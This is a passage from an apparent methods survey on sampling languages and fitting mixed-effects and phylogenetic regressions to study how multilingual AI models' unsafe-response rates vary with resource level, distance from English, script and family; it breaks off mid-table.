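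Thirty of the 41 languages are Indo-European, and the rest belong to six other families. Averaging within each family and then across the seven families gives 55.3 for Method A and 60.1 for Method B. Most of Method B's lead comes from Tamil, the only Dravidian language in the sample, and without it the lead is less than a point. Weighting families equally therefore creates its own problem, because the single Tamil score counts as much as the 30 Indo-European scores combined.

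Language family also doesn't fully explain the pattern. Method B was better in Greek, Russian, Macedonian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian, which are all Indo-European but don't use the Latin alphabet. Pikuliak and Šimko recommend examining the results for each language, with knowledge of families, structures and scripts, before trusting any average. They also warn that balanced sampling still requires judgement about which families, and which languages within them, to include.

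### Choosing languages by measured distance

Linguists often avoid choosing languages by their grammar, because grammar is what they want to study. Safety researchers study model behaviour, so they can choose languages by grammar without circular reasoning. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for this in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*.

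The procedure starts with Grambank, which it converts into 209 yes-or-no features. It leaves out languages with more than 25% of their data missing, then computes a distance for every remaining pair:

Distance = √[(209/*c*) × *d*]

Here *c* is the number of features recorded for both languages and *d* is the number on which they differ. If two languages have 160 features recorded for both and differ on 60 of them, the distance is √(1.306 × 60), or about 8.9. The factor 209/*c* compensates for missing data, on the assumption that the languages would differ as often on the unrecorded features as on the recorded ones. A final step rescales all distances to run from 0 to 1.

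Both selection rules begin with the language that has the largest total distance from all the others, then add the language farthest from it. After that, *MaxSum* keeps adding the language with the largest total distance from those already chosen, while *MaxMin* keeps adding the language whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away.

Suppose the sample already contains languages A and B. Candidate C is 0.2 from A and 0.9 from B, and candidate D is 0.5 from each. MaxSum picks C because its distances add up to 1.1, compared with 1.0 for D. MaxMin picks D because the closest sampled language is 0.5 away, compared with 0.2 for C. MaxSum therefore suits a variety sample, which should include extremes, while MaxMin suits a probability sample, which should avoid near-duplicates.

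Language family was a poor substitute for measured distance. For 32.42% of the languages in Grambank, the language with the most similar grammar belonged to another family. When Ploeger and colleagues drew samples of 20 languages, the average distance was 0.75 whether they chose the languages completely at random or spread them across families. MaxSum reached 0.86 and MaxMin 0.84, but both rules select for distance, so they were bound to do well on this measure.

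A harder test for a sample of 20 languages is predicting the average for a much larger set. The table compares samples for a model that classified Bible verses by topic in 1,506 languages and another that translated 89 languages into English. The results for random sampling are averages over ten samples.

| Languages | Topics, % correct | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.1 | 32.7 |
| Most used in "diverse" papers | 59.7 | 46.6 |
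| Random, by family | 8.6 | 32.7 |
| Random, by genus | 10.3 | 33.0 |
| MaxSum | 5.9 | 30.1 |
| MaxMin | 13.6 | 31.5 |

Results from the languages that researchers usually choose were far too favourable, with an average score on the topic test nearly six times the true average. But choosing languages with the two distance rules, MaxSum and MaxMin, did not give better estimates of the averages than random sampling by genus. A single random sample can still be unrepresentative, since topic scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points across the genus samples. Even so, a safety researcher who wants the average unsafe-response rate over many languages has little reason to prefer either rule to a random sample. The rules are more useful for testing whether a model that refuses reliably in familiar languages also does so in structurally unusual ones.

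### Diverse grammar but similar resources

A sample of languages with varied grammar can still provide little evidence about the effect of resource level. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) criticizes an earlier safety study for concluding that the internal signal linked to refusal works in much the same way across languages, whatever their resource level. The earlier study covered 14 languages, including Japanese, Arabic and Thai, but only Yoruba was clearly low-resource. Ivanova calls the conclusion "typologically diverse but not resource-diverse". Yoruba also behaved differently from most of the others, but with only one clearly low-resource language, it's impossible to tell whether the cause was scarce text or something particular to Yoruba.

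Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, partly because a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi was enough to check the translations. On Joshi and colleagues' resource scale, Belarusian is in class 3, the same as Thai, while Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba. The additions improve the range of resource levels, but Ivanova acknowledges that three languages and one model are a small basis for generalizing. All three languages also use Cyrillic and have had long contact with Russian, and either factor could explain similar results across them.

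### Can any sample be independent?

Some linguists consider the search for independent languages hopeless. Families may have common ancestors too ancient for anyone to detect, and contact may link languages across continents. No rule for choosing languages can remove dependence that nobody knows about. Stricter rules also discard more data. Keeping one language per family from the 24 official languages of the European Union would leave only three: one Indo-European, one Uralic, and Maltese.

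The alternative is to keep every language and account for the dependence between them in the statistical model. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker (2021) did this in *Statistical bias control in typology*, using a large, unbalanced sample. They tested whether putting the verb before the object affects a language's use of prefixes and suffixes. Once their model accounted for ancestry and location, word order had no effect. To account for ancestry, they used phylogenetic regression, a method biologists developed in the 1980s that uses family trees.

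This is a good argument against discarding languages just to make an ordinary significance test valid. But the sample still has to contain the variation that the researchers want to explain. If a study includes no high-resource language that is far from English, a regression can correct for how the included languages are related, but its predictions for the missing kind depend entirely on the assumption that the same trends hold there. It makes more sense to choose languages for variety first and then model how they are related.

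### Twelve languages in six pairs

Suppose a team can test 12 languages and wants to separate the effect of scarce text from that of distance from English. It could choose six pairs of relatives, each with one well-resourced and one poorly resourced language:

| Distance from English | Much text | Little text | Main scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer | German | Yiddish | Latin, Hebrew |
| Closer | Dutch | West Frisian | Latin, Latin |
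| Closer | French | Occitan | Latin, Latin |
| Farther | Turkish | Bashkir | Latin, Cyrillic |
| Farther | Persian | Tajik | Arabic, Cyrillic |
| Farther | Indonesian | Javanese | Latin, Latin |

The labels are provisional. Before testing any model, the team should calculate the distances from Grambank and replace pairs that don't fit. Indonesian, for example, may prove too close to English, since both put the verb between subject and object. Persian and Indonesian have much less text than German, so the analysis should use actual crawl shares as well as the two labels.

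If the labels hold, resource level and distance are uncorrelated, so the design avoids the loss of precision that comes from collinearity.

The analysis starts by subtracting the unsafe-response rate in the better-resourced language of each pair from the rate in the other. Much of what the two languages share, such as inherited grammar, then cancels out. Suppose the gaps, in percentage points, are:

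| | Different scripts | Same script |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to English | 9 | 3, 3 |
| Farther from English | 16, 14 | 9 |

The average gap is 9 points (*p* ≈ 0.01). It is 13 points for the pairs far from English and 5 for the others, which suggests that scarce text does 8 points more harm in languages far from English. But two of the three distant pairs also differ in script, compared with one of the three closer pairs. Among pairs that differ in script, the extra harm is 6 points (15 against 9), and it is also 6 among pairs that match (9 against 3). A difference in script also adds 6 points at either distance.

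Real results would be less tidy, and six gaps provide little power. A *t*-test has about an 80% chance of detecting the average gap only if the true gap is about 1.4 times the standard deviation between pairs, or about 8 points with the spread in this example. If the team looked only at direction, all six pairs would have to agree to reach significance (*p* = 0.03), since five out of six gives *p* = 0.22. The comparisons of distance and script rest on even fewer pairs. In the pairs with different scripts, the two languages differ in both script and amount of text. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so the team could test the effect of script more cleanly by giving a model the same Serbian prompts in both.

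Languages with little text that closely resemble English are the hardest group to sample well. Nearly all the candidates are Germanic or Romance languages of Europe, so their structural similarity to English comes with shared ancestry, vocabulary and contact. A model may also learn much of what it needs for them from related languages with more text. Creoles, such as Nigerian Pidgin, could add variety, but linguists disagree about where they belong in family trees and often leave them out of samples.

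High-resource languages far from English are easier to find but harder to pair with close relatives. Japanese and Korean would be obvious choices, but their close relatives, such as the Ryukyuan languages and Jeju, have very little text and few available translators. The team could include Japanese and Korean without partners, but the analysis would be less balanced. Some languages in the table would also be difficult to check. Ivanova was least confident about the Bashkir translations, because knowing Russian helps mainly with Bashkir's loanwords.

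### The conflict with numbers of users

The design leaves out Hindi, Bengali and Swahili but includes West Frisian and Occitan, which have far fewer speakers, so it does not suit a developer that wants to protect as many people as possible. Speaker numbers are a poor guide to resource level, so one sample can rarely both cover the most speakers and represent the range of resource levels. In Ivanova's table, Yoruba has more native speakers than Polish (47 million against 40 million) but is two resource classes lower.

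The two purposes also require different averages. Suppose a model's unsafe-response rate is 4% in a language with 100 million users and 30% in one with 1 million. The average over languages is 17%, which reflects how unevenly the safety training works. The average weighted by users is about 4.3%, which is closer to what a typical user would encounter. The weighted average is a poor measure of the risk of deliberate misuse, because someone seeking harmful answers can switch to the weaker language. A developer could test its most widely used languages as a fixed list and use a separate, balanced sample to study why the rates differ.

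## Mixed-effects models: what they correct and what they cannot

Even in a well-chosen sample, answers that share a prompt, model, language or language family resemble one another. Averaging the answers in each language removes the dependence among them but hides the differences between prompts and between models. A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that keeps every answer and estimates all these sources of variation together.

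### A regression for unsafe answers

Suppose several models have answered the same harmful prompts in many languages. A suitable regression would be:

Log-odds of an unsafe answer = β₀ + (β₁ + *s*ₘ)*R*ₗ + β₂*D*ₗ + *a*ₚ + *b*ₘ + *c*ₗ + *f*ₖ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds for an average prompt and model when *R* and *D* are zero |
| β₁ | Average effect of resource level, *R* (the logarithm of crawl share) |
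| *s*ₘ | How far model *m* departs from that average effect |
| β₂ | Effect of distance from English, *D* |
| *a*ₚ | How provocative prompt *p* is |
| *b*ₘ | How unsafe model *m* is in general |
| *c*ₗ | How unsafe language *l* is, beyond what the other terms predict |
| *f*ₖ | What the languages of family *k* have in common |

The β terms are *fixed effects*, which have one value for all the data. The others are *random effects*. The regression assumes that the values of each random effect follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the curve's width. Terms such as *a*ₚ, which shift the log-odds by a constant amount, are random intercepts, and *s*ₘ is a random slope.

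Let *R* be 0 for a crawl share of 1%, and *D* be 0 for an average distance from English. If β₀ is −2, an average model has a 12% chance of answering an average prompt unsafely in a language where *R* and *D* are both 0. Suppose β₁ is −0.3 and β₂ is 0.2, and consider a language with a share of 0.01% (*R* = −2) that is one standard deviation farther from English than average (*D* = 1). For a model that is unusually sensitive to scarce text, with *s* = −0.2, the log-odds are −2 + (−0.3 − 0.2) × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.8, which is a 31% chance. If the language is also less safe than its resource level and distance predict, with *c* = 0.4, the chance is 40%.

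Most safety data need one more random intercept, for each combination of model and language. A developer may have trained only one model on refusals written in Swahili, which would affect all of that model's Swahili answers. Without this term, the regression would treat those answers as independent evidence.

Prompts, models and languages are *crossed*, because every model receives every prompt in every language. The regression can therefore separate the effect of a provocative prompt from the effect of a language, since the prompt tends to elicit unsafe responses in other languages too. Languages are *nested* in families, because each belongs to only one. The regression can separate Swahili's effect from its family's effect only by comparing Swahili with other languages from that family in the sample.

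Researchers can treat some groups as random and others as fixed. *RedVox* (2026), a safety test of speech models, uses random intercepts for test items and speakers but fixed effects for languages and models. Spanish roughly doubled the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer compared with English, and switching from GPT-realtime2 to Voxtral multiplied those odds by 30. Fixed effects suit questions about these particular languages and models, but they don't show how much an untested language might differ.

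### Partial pooling

When languages are a random effect, the regression doesn't take each language's observed rate at face value. It moves the rate towards the one that the other terms predict, and it moves it farther when the language has fewer data. This is *partial pooling*, or shrinkage. On the scale of percentages, it works roughly like this:

Estimate = predicted rate + *w* × (observed rate − predicted rate)

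*w* = τ²/(τ² + *v*)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates around the predicted rates, and *v* is the sampling variance of the observed rate. Suppose τ is 6 percentage points, and a model gives unsafe answers to 30% of the prompts in a language where the regression predicts 15%.

| Prompts | Sampling error of the rate | *w* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.1 points | 0.41 | 21% |
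| 100 | 3.6 points | 0.74 | 26% |
| 400 | 1.8 points | 0.92 | 29% |

With only 25 prompts, a rate as high as 30% is probably partly due to luck. Shrinkage makes the worst of many noisy results less exaggerated, and on average it brings the estimates closer to the true rates. But if a language has few prompts, shrinkage can make it look fairly ordinary even when the model is much less safe in it. A developer deciding whether to release a model in that language should also look at the raw rate and its interval.

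### What a family intercept does to the slope

In the earlier invented example of ten languages in two families, an ordinary regression gave a slope of −4.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in text, although there was no relationship within either family.

A family intercept allows for the possibility that the two families differ for some other reason. How much this changes the slope depends on how much families usually differ:

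| Assumed standard deviation between families | Slope | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −4.6 | −5.8 to −3.4 |
| 2 points | −3.4 | −5.9 to −0.9 |
| 5 points | −1.4 | −5.1 to 2.3 |
| 10 points | −0.5 | −4.6 to 3.7 |

If families usually differ a lot, the gap between these two is weak evidence about the effect of resource level, so the regression relies more on comparisons within families. The correction works well when the researcher knows the standard deviation between families. In practice, the regression has to estimate it from the same data, and two families provide almost no information about it.

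### Slopes that vary between models

A regression with one resource slope for all models assumes that scarce text affects each of them equally. If it doesn't, the standard error is too small for a claim about models in general. The variance of the average slope is roughly:

*v* + ω²/*M*

Here *v* is the error from testing a limited number of prompts and languages, ω is the standard deviation of the true slopes and *M* is the number of models. Omitting the random slope sets ω to zero, so adding prompts and languages seems to make the average slope ever more precise, even if the true slopes differ between models.

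Kanepajs and colleagues estimated five slopes, one per model, using one rate per language. The slopes average −0.53 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.34 based on the spread between models. The 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 0.4, so these models don't establish a general relationship, even though two of the slopes were individually significant. The interval is probably still too narrow for claims about other languages, because all five models answered in the same 24 languages and any peculiarity of that set would shift all the slopes together.

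Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) studied models' moral verdicts on stories, using a random intercept for each model but no random slope. The average effect of presenting a story in Chinese was close to zero because some models became more lenient and others harsher. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of Indic languages, reports results for each model separately because the pooled effects of language on answers to harmful and harmless prompts also averaged opposite effects.

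Researchers sometimes omit random slopes because they have too little data to estimate them. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* started with a regression that included random slopes and intercepts for the model, the training language and the evaluation language. The software couldn't find a stable solution, so the researchers removed slopes until it could, which left only intercepts. The study had four models, too few to estimate how much slopes vary between models. The final regression ignores this variation, so the very small *p*-values for typological distance probably overstate the evidence that the effect holds for other models.

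### The same questions in two languages

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) give a clear justification for their random effects in *INCLUDE-2.0*. Their benchmark contains more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. They tested whether larger open models had a smaller accuracy gap between English and the original language on questions whose answers don't depend on the region. The outcome was whether the model answered correctly, so the results concern knowledge rather than safety.

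The regression includes model size, the language of the question (English or the original) and their interaction. It has random intercepts for the question, its original language and the model's family (such as Llama or Qwen), and a slope for size that varies by model family. Romanou and colleagues explain that without the random effects, the regression would treat correlated answers as independent and give intervals that are too narrow.

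Asking a question in its original language lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 31% (odds ratio 0.69) for a model of average size. Larger models did better overall, but the interaction between size and language was 0.08 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.45), so it is unclear whether the gap narrows with size. The size slopes ranged from 0.08 for Apertus to 0.57 for Gemma, although four of the six model families had only two sizes.

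The regression has no random slope for the gap with English, so it gives every language the same gap, apart from the effect of model size. In the paper's separate tests on questions about particular regions, Apertus-70B did significantly better in English for 38 languages and in the original language for 14. If the gap also varies on the other questions, the regression understates the uncertainty about the gap in a new language.

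In the paper's logistic model, leaving out the random intercept for each question reduced both the size effect (from 0.43 to 0.34) and the language effect (from −0.37 to −0.29) by a little over a fifth. This is normal, because a coefficient from a model with the intercept describes how the odds change for a given question, while one from a model without it describes the change in the average across easy and hard questions, which is smaller on the log-odds scale. Odds ratios from safety studies with and without prompt intercepts are therefore not directly comparable.

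### Similarity measures that overlap

Random effects don't help a regression separate predictors that vary together. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) covers 263 languages and tests how well language tools trained on one language work on others. It uses mixed-effects regressions, with the training and test languages as random effects, to find which kinds of similarity between languages predict success.

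Vocabulary similarity and relatedness, meaning closeness in the family tree, had a correlation of 0.87. In the regression for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, relatedness had a coefficient of 0.36 and vocabulary similarity had one of −0.13, both highly significant. The negative coefficient links shared vocabulary to worse transfer only among pairs of languages that are equally similar on every other measure, and few such pairs exist. Choosing the training language with the most similar vocabulary worked nearly as well as choosing by grammar, with an average loss of 8 points compared with the best possible choice, against 7 for grammar.

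Blaschke and colleagues warn readers to take these correlations into account when interpreting the coefficients. The regressions also needed a value for every measure, which cut the parsing data from 70 training and 153 test languages to 19 and 31. A safety study that adds several distances to its regression would face the same problem and would usually lose languages with little documentation first.

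### Explaining 79% and 92% of the differences between languages

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) analysed seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. Nine benchmarks test knowledge and understanding, and six test reasoning. They all measure capability, not safety.

A preliminary test of whether scores differ between resource tiers gave a *p*-value below 10⁻²⁶⁷ for the understanding benchmarks. Sixty-three languages can't provide that much evidence. The test treated more than a thousand scores as independent, even though many came from the same languages and models.

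The mixed-effects analysis avoids this by giving each language a random intercept. The first regression includes only the benchmark, the model and the language. The second adds resource class, three distances from English (in structure, sound and geography), script and language family. If these features explain why languages differ, the language intercepts should vary less in the second regression.

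| | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between languages, without features | 7.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Standard deviation between languages, with features | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of variance explained | 79% | 92% |
| 90% interval for that share | 57% to 93% | 73% to 99% |

The share explained is 1 minus the ratio of the two variances. For understanding, 1 − (3.5/7.8)² is about 80%. The published 79% differs slightly because it is an average over many plausible values.

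A third regression adds the number of tokens per word and the similarity between the model's internal representations of the language and of English, both of which depend on the model and the language. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor, with 90% intervals.

| Predictor | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Resource class | 2.2 (−0.5 to 5.0) | 3.7 (0.2 to 7.0) |
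| Structural distance | −1.2 (−4.5 to 2.0) | 2.5 (−1.5 to 7.0) |
| Sound distance | 0.9 (−0.4 to 2.0) | 0.7 (−1.2 to 3.0) |
| Geographic distance | −1.1 (−4.1 to 2.0) | −0.7 (−4.4 to 3.0) |
| Tokens per word | −2.1 (−5.0 to 0.5) | −5.1 (−11.2 to 0.7) |
| Internal similarity to English | 6.5 (5.1 to 7.9) | 9.4 (7.4 to 11.6) |

The intervals for all three distances include zero, yet the features together explain most of the variance. These results can both be true because the features overlap. The variance explained includes everything the features predict together, while each coefficient measures only what one feature adds to the others. If structural distance, family and script all separate the same high-scoring languages from the same low-scoring ones, they predict scores well as a group, but dropping any one of them makes the predictions little worse.

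The two sets of numbers also come from different regressions. The 79% and 92% come from the second, which leaves out tokens per word and internal similarity. Its resource coefficients were larger, at 3.8 points for understanding and 5.7 for reasoning, and both intervals excluded zero. Because tokenization and internal similarity may depend on the amount of text, these coefficients are a better guide to the total effect of text quantity, although other differences between languages may still confound them.

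### What 17 families do to the estimate

The paper variously gives the number of language families as 8, 17 and about 19. With the 17 families and 15 scripts given in one table, the second regression estimates 34 coefficients from 63 languages. In an ordinary regression, 34 irrelevant predictors would appear to explain 55% of the variance between languages on average. The Bayesian estimate partly accounts for the number of coefficients, so the 79% and 92% are not inflated as much. But estimating so many coefficients leaves little information for estimating the unexplained variance, which helps explain the wide intervals.

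Family and script also don't explain why languages score differently. A family's coefficient combines the effects of everything its languages share, such as grammar, region, web sources and the quality of the translated questions. If a sample contains only one language from a family, the coefficient can fit that language's score almost exactly without being evidence about the family.

Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that most of the variation between languages is predictable before anyone runs a benchmark. However, their regression has no family coefficient for a language from a new family. They also checked a different prediction method, which predicted a language's scores on one benchmark to within about 4 points for understanding and 7 for reasoning. But the training data could include the same language's scores on other benchmarks, so this check doesn't establish how predictable scores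 are for a new family. A stricter test would leave out all the data for a whole family.

Some results also depend on how a predictor's effect varies between models. Uppadhyay and colleagues allowed the effect of tokens per word to differ by model, and for reasoning this effect had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between models. Its average was −5.1 points, so opposite effects do not fully cancel out, contrary to their explanation. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about four in five models would do worse as words split into more tokens. The interval for the average effect includes zero partly because seven models are too few to estimate such a variable effect precisely.

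They didn't let the effect of resource class vary between models, arguing that this would imply each model has its own typology. But a random slope would mean only that the same property affects models differently. Average scores were 20 points higher in the highest resource class than in the lowest for Sarvam-30B, and 37 points higher for Qwen3.5-4B. The intervals for resource class may therefore be too narrow, and the one for reasoning in the third regression only just excludes zero at the 90% level.

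### Twelve languages in ten scripts

Uppadhyay and colleagues also tested translation and summarisation in 12 South Asian languages, eight Indo-Aryan and four Dravidian. Nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language. Adding the language features raised the standard deviation between languages from 1.4 points to 30.4, when it should have reduced it. The formula for the share of variance explained by the features would give about −47,000%.

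This happened because the regression couldn't separate the effects of script and language. If Tamil is the only language in its script, adding 5 points to the script's coefficient and subtracting 5 from the language's intercept leaves every prediction the same. The regression had 14 coefficients (nine for script, one for family and four for the numerical features), which is more than the number of languages. The data couldn't determine the remaining variation between languages, so the estimate of it depended heavily on the regression's initial assumptions. The researchers recognised the problem and didn't interpret the result.

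They suggest adding translation between English and a language such as Spanish. This would add another script and another branch of languages, but the Tamil script would still occur only once. To separate script from language, a study needs several languages in the same script, or the same language in several scripts. Many South Asian scripts are used for only one major language, so testing a language in both its usual script and a Latin transcription may be the only practical choice.

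### Too few groups

Safety studies rarely include many families. Suppose the estimated standard deviation between families is 5 percentage points. Even if researchers could measure each family's average perfectly, the 95% interval would be wide:

| Families | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 to 14.4 points |
| 10 | 3.4 to 9.1 points |
| 20 | 3.8 to 7.3 points |

Ifebi and colleagues tested 18 languages from nine families, but six of those families have only one language in the sample. Only the other three, Indo-European, Atlantic-Congo and Austronesian, can help separate variation between families from variation between languages within a family. If every family had only one language, the regression could estimate only the combined variation, and a family intercept would add nothing.

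When a study has few groups, the software often estimates the variance between them as exactly zero. Suppose a study has five pairs of related languages, and family accounts for a fifth of the variation that the predictors leave unexplained. The standard method will still estimate the family variance as zero about 36% of the time. The family term then has no effect, and the regression treats related languages as independent.

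Statisticians call such a result a *singular fit*, and researchers can mistake it for evidence that groups don't differ. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) estimated a variance of 0.001 between ten models, with a standard error of 0.028, and took this as a sign that its effects were consistent across models. But a variance of 0.05 would also fit these numbers, and that would mean a standard deviation of about 0.22, larger than the study's prompting-style effect of 0.19. The variance also measures differences in the models' overall levels, not in how they respond to the predictors. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) handles the problem better by labeling one of its regressions as singular and another as nearly so, and leaving both out of its conclusions.

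### Clustered errors or Bayesian priors

Clustered standard errors are one alternative. They leave the slope unchanged and don't require family effects to be normally distributed, but they need many groups. In the example with two families, clustering by family would leave the slope at −4.6 and give it a standard error of exactly zero.

Researchers also have to cluster standard errors by the right group. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) found that asking for an answer in Chinese rather than English reduced task success by 11 percentage points. It clustered standard errors by test item, which suits a conclusion about Chinese but not one about languages in general.

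*Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of models that use software tools, clustered 174,928 observations by model and describes its intervals as approximate because there were only 27 models. Its regression gave each model a fixed effect, and no finite coefficient fits a rate of zero. It therefore had to exclude the three safest models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which had no harmful outcomes. *Lumen-bench* bases its conclusions about languages on a separate comparison that gives each model one paired difference.

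A random intercept would keep those three models in the analysis, because partial pooling gives them low but finite odds. A Bayesian regression also adds a *prior*, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the researcher sees the data. A prior for the variation between families can keep the estimate of that variation away from zero and rule out absurdly large values.

With few families, though, the answer depends heavily on the prior. In the two-family example, a prior concentrated near 2 points would support a resource effect, while one near 10 would not. Researchers can base the prior on earlier tests with more languages and repeat the analysis with several reasonable alternatives. If the conclusion changes with the prior, the study doesn't have enough families to support it. For five or ten families, a Bayesian regression is still usually the better choice, because clustered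 standard errors are unreliable with so few.

### Confounding within and between families

A random intercept also assumes that family effects are unrelated to resource level. They probably are related, because families differ in wealth, script and distance from English as well as in the amount of text. The estimated slope then mixes the within-family relationship with the between-family one.

Researchers can separate the two by replacing resource level with two predictors, the family's average and each language's difference from that average. In the two-family example, the slope is −5 between families and 0 within them. The within-family slope is based only on comparisons between languages in the same family, so nothing that affects a whole family equally can bias it. Estimating it requires several languages per family with different amounts of text.

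The within-family slope can be confounded too. If developers wrote refusals in French but none in Albanian, which has less text, part of the refusals' effect would be counted as an effect of ordinary text. No random effect can correct this, because the model is missing a predictor, the number of refusals written in each language, rather than a grouping variable.

Family intercepts also treat all languages in a family as equally related. They give Dutch the same expected similarity to Hindi as to German, although the ancestors of Dutch and Hindi separated thousands of years before those of Dutch and German. Phylogenetic regression replaces the single family label with a measure of how closely each pair of languages is related.

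## Phylogenetic regression: using the family tree of languages

Phylogenetic regression is ordinary regression, except that it allows the errors of related languages to be correlated and takes the size of each correlation from a family tree. Linguists now use it to test claims about grammar and culture.

### From a tree to a table of correlations

The regression equation is:

*y* = *X*β + ε

In a safety test, *y* lists the unsafe-response rate in each language. *X* lists the predictors, such as the logarithm of crawl share, with a column of ones for the intercept. β contains the intercept and slopes, and ε contains the errors, the part of each rate that the predictors don't explain. An ordinary regression assumes that the errors are independent. A phylogenetic regression assumes:

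ε ~ N(0, σ²*C*)

The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ², and the table *C* gives the correlation between every pair of languages.

To fill in *C*, researchers need a tree with branch lengths and an assumption about how a trait changes along the branches. The simplest assumption is *Brownian motion*, in which the trait moves up or down at random in many small, independent steps. The variance of its total change along a branch is then proportional to the branch's length. Two languages share every step from the root to their last common ancestor and none afterwards, so their covariance is proportional to the length of that shared path. If every language is equally far from the root, the correlation between two languages is the length of their shared path divided by their distance from the root.

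Suppose a study covers four languages. Languages 1 and 2 are close relatives that separated 80% of the way from the root to the present. So did languages 3 and 4, but the two pairs share no branch. The table *C* is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The variance of the average rate is σ² times the sum of all 16 entries, divided by 4². That is 7.2σ²/16, or 0.45σ². An average over *n* independent languages has variance σ²/*n*, which equals 0.45σ² when *n* is about 2.2, so these four languages estimate the average as precisely as about 2.2 independent ones would.

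### Generalized least squares

*Generalized least squares* estimates the intercept and slopes while allowing for these correlations:

β̂ = (*X*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*y*

The formula is easier to understand as a weighted average of separate comparisons. Felsenstein noticed that subtracting one relative's value from another's removes the effect of everything that happened before they separated. The difference between languages 1 and 2 reflects only later changes, so it is independent of the difference between languages 3 and 4. The difference between the two pairs' averages is a third independent comparison.

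Suppose the four languages have logarithms of crawl share of 1, 0, −1 and −2, and unsafe-response rates of 5%, 7%, 15% and 17%.

| Comparison | Slope | Variance | Weight, ordinary regression | Weight, phylogenetic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2 | −2 | 0.4σ² | 10% | 35% |
| 3 with 4 | −2 | 0.4σ² | 10% | 35% |
| First pair with second pair | −5 | 1.8σ² | 80% | 31% |

Ordinary regression gives a slope of −4.4 points for each tenfold increase in text, and phylogenetic regression gives −2.9. Ordinary regression relies mostly on the gap between the pairs, but any other difference between the pairs could also explain that gap. Phylogenetic regression gives more weight to comparisons between close relatives, because they share much of what could distort the comparison, and what they share cancels out.

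The correction can therefore make an estimate more precise. If the correlations in *C* are right, the standard error is 0.37σ for the phylogenetic slope and 0.54σ for the ordinary slope, which the usual formula would understate as 0.45σ. The effective sample size of 2.2 applies only to the average. Closely related languages with different amounts of text provide a lot of information about the slope.

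### Pagel's λ

Real errors may be less correlated than Brownian motion predicts. *Pagel's λ* is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies every correlation between different languages. At λ = 1, the correlations stay the same. At λ = 0.5, the correlation within each pair falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the four languages provide as much information as 2.9 independent ones. At λ = 0, the method becomes ordinary regression, which is equivalent to assuming that every language branched off separately at the root of the tree.

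Researchers usually estimate λ from the data, but in biologists' simulations these estimates were unreliable with fewer than about 20 species. In the earlier example of ten languages in two families, the standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates a correlation of zero within families, so the correction leaves the slope at −4.6. A common variant, restricted maximum likelihood, estimates a correlation of about 0.9, which gives a slope of −1.1. Both correlations fit the data almost equally well.

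Sampling error from the prompts also lowers λ. Suppose the true rates of two related languages have a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 36 squared points, and the limited number of prompts adds an independent error with a variance of 9 to each rate. The observed correlation will be 0.64. A regression can avoid this problem by including the known sampling error as a separate term.

### A second term for contact

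A tree assigns no correlation to unrelated neighbours such as Hungarian and Slovak. Researchers can add a second table, *G*, based on distance:

Covariance of the errors = *a* × *T* + *b* × *G* + *c* × *I*

*T* contains the correlations from the tree, and *I* represents variation specific to each language. The regression estimates the three variances *a*, *b* and *c*. A common choice for *G* is exp(−*d*/*r*), where *d* is the distance between two languages and *r* sets how quickly similarity fades.

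Suppose the variances are 6, 3 and 1 and *r* is 500 kilometres. The model gives two unrelated languages 200 kilometres apart a correlation of 3 × 0.67/10, or 0.20, because they are close together. It gives two distant relatives separated by an ocean a similar correlation of 6 × 0.3/10, or 0.18, because they share 30% of their history.

Geographic distances between languages are less precise than they look. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a study of word meanings in 81 languages, assigns each language a single central point and measures the distances between those points. A single point may suit Slovak, but it doesn't suit English or Spanish, which people speak on several continents. For an AI model, languages may also be in contact through websites and translations, which geographic distance doesn't measure.

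### Two claims under three models

Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much these choices can matter by testing two claims about languages in three ways.

The first claim is that languages with prefixes tend to put words such as "in" before the noun, as prepositions, while languages with suffixes tend to put them after it. In data on 422 languages, prepositions occur in 92% of the strongly prefixing languages and 21% of the strongly suffixing ones. The second claim is that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Jäger tests this on 1,182 languages.

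The first model treats all languages as independent. The hierarchical model separates correlation between language families from correlation within them. The phylogenetic model keeps the family term, lets both traits change along the branches of a tree, and estimates whether those changes are correlated. The table gives the correlations with 95% intervals.

| Model | Prefixes and prepositions | Speakers and sounds |
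|---|---|---|
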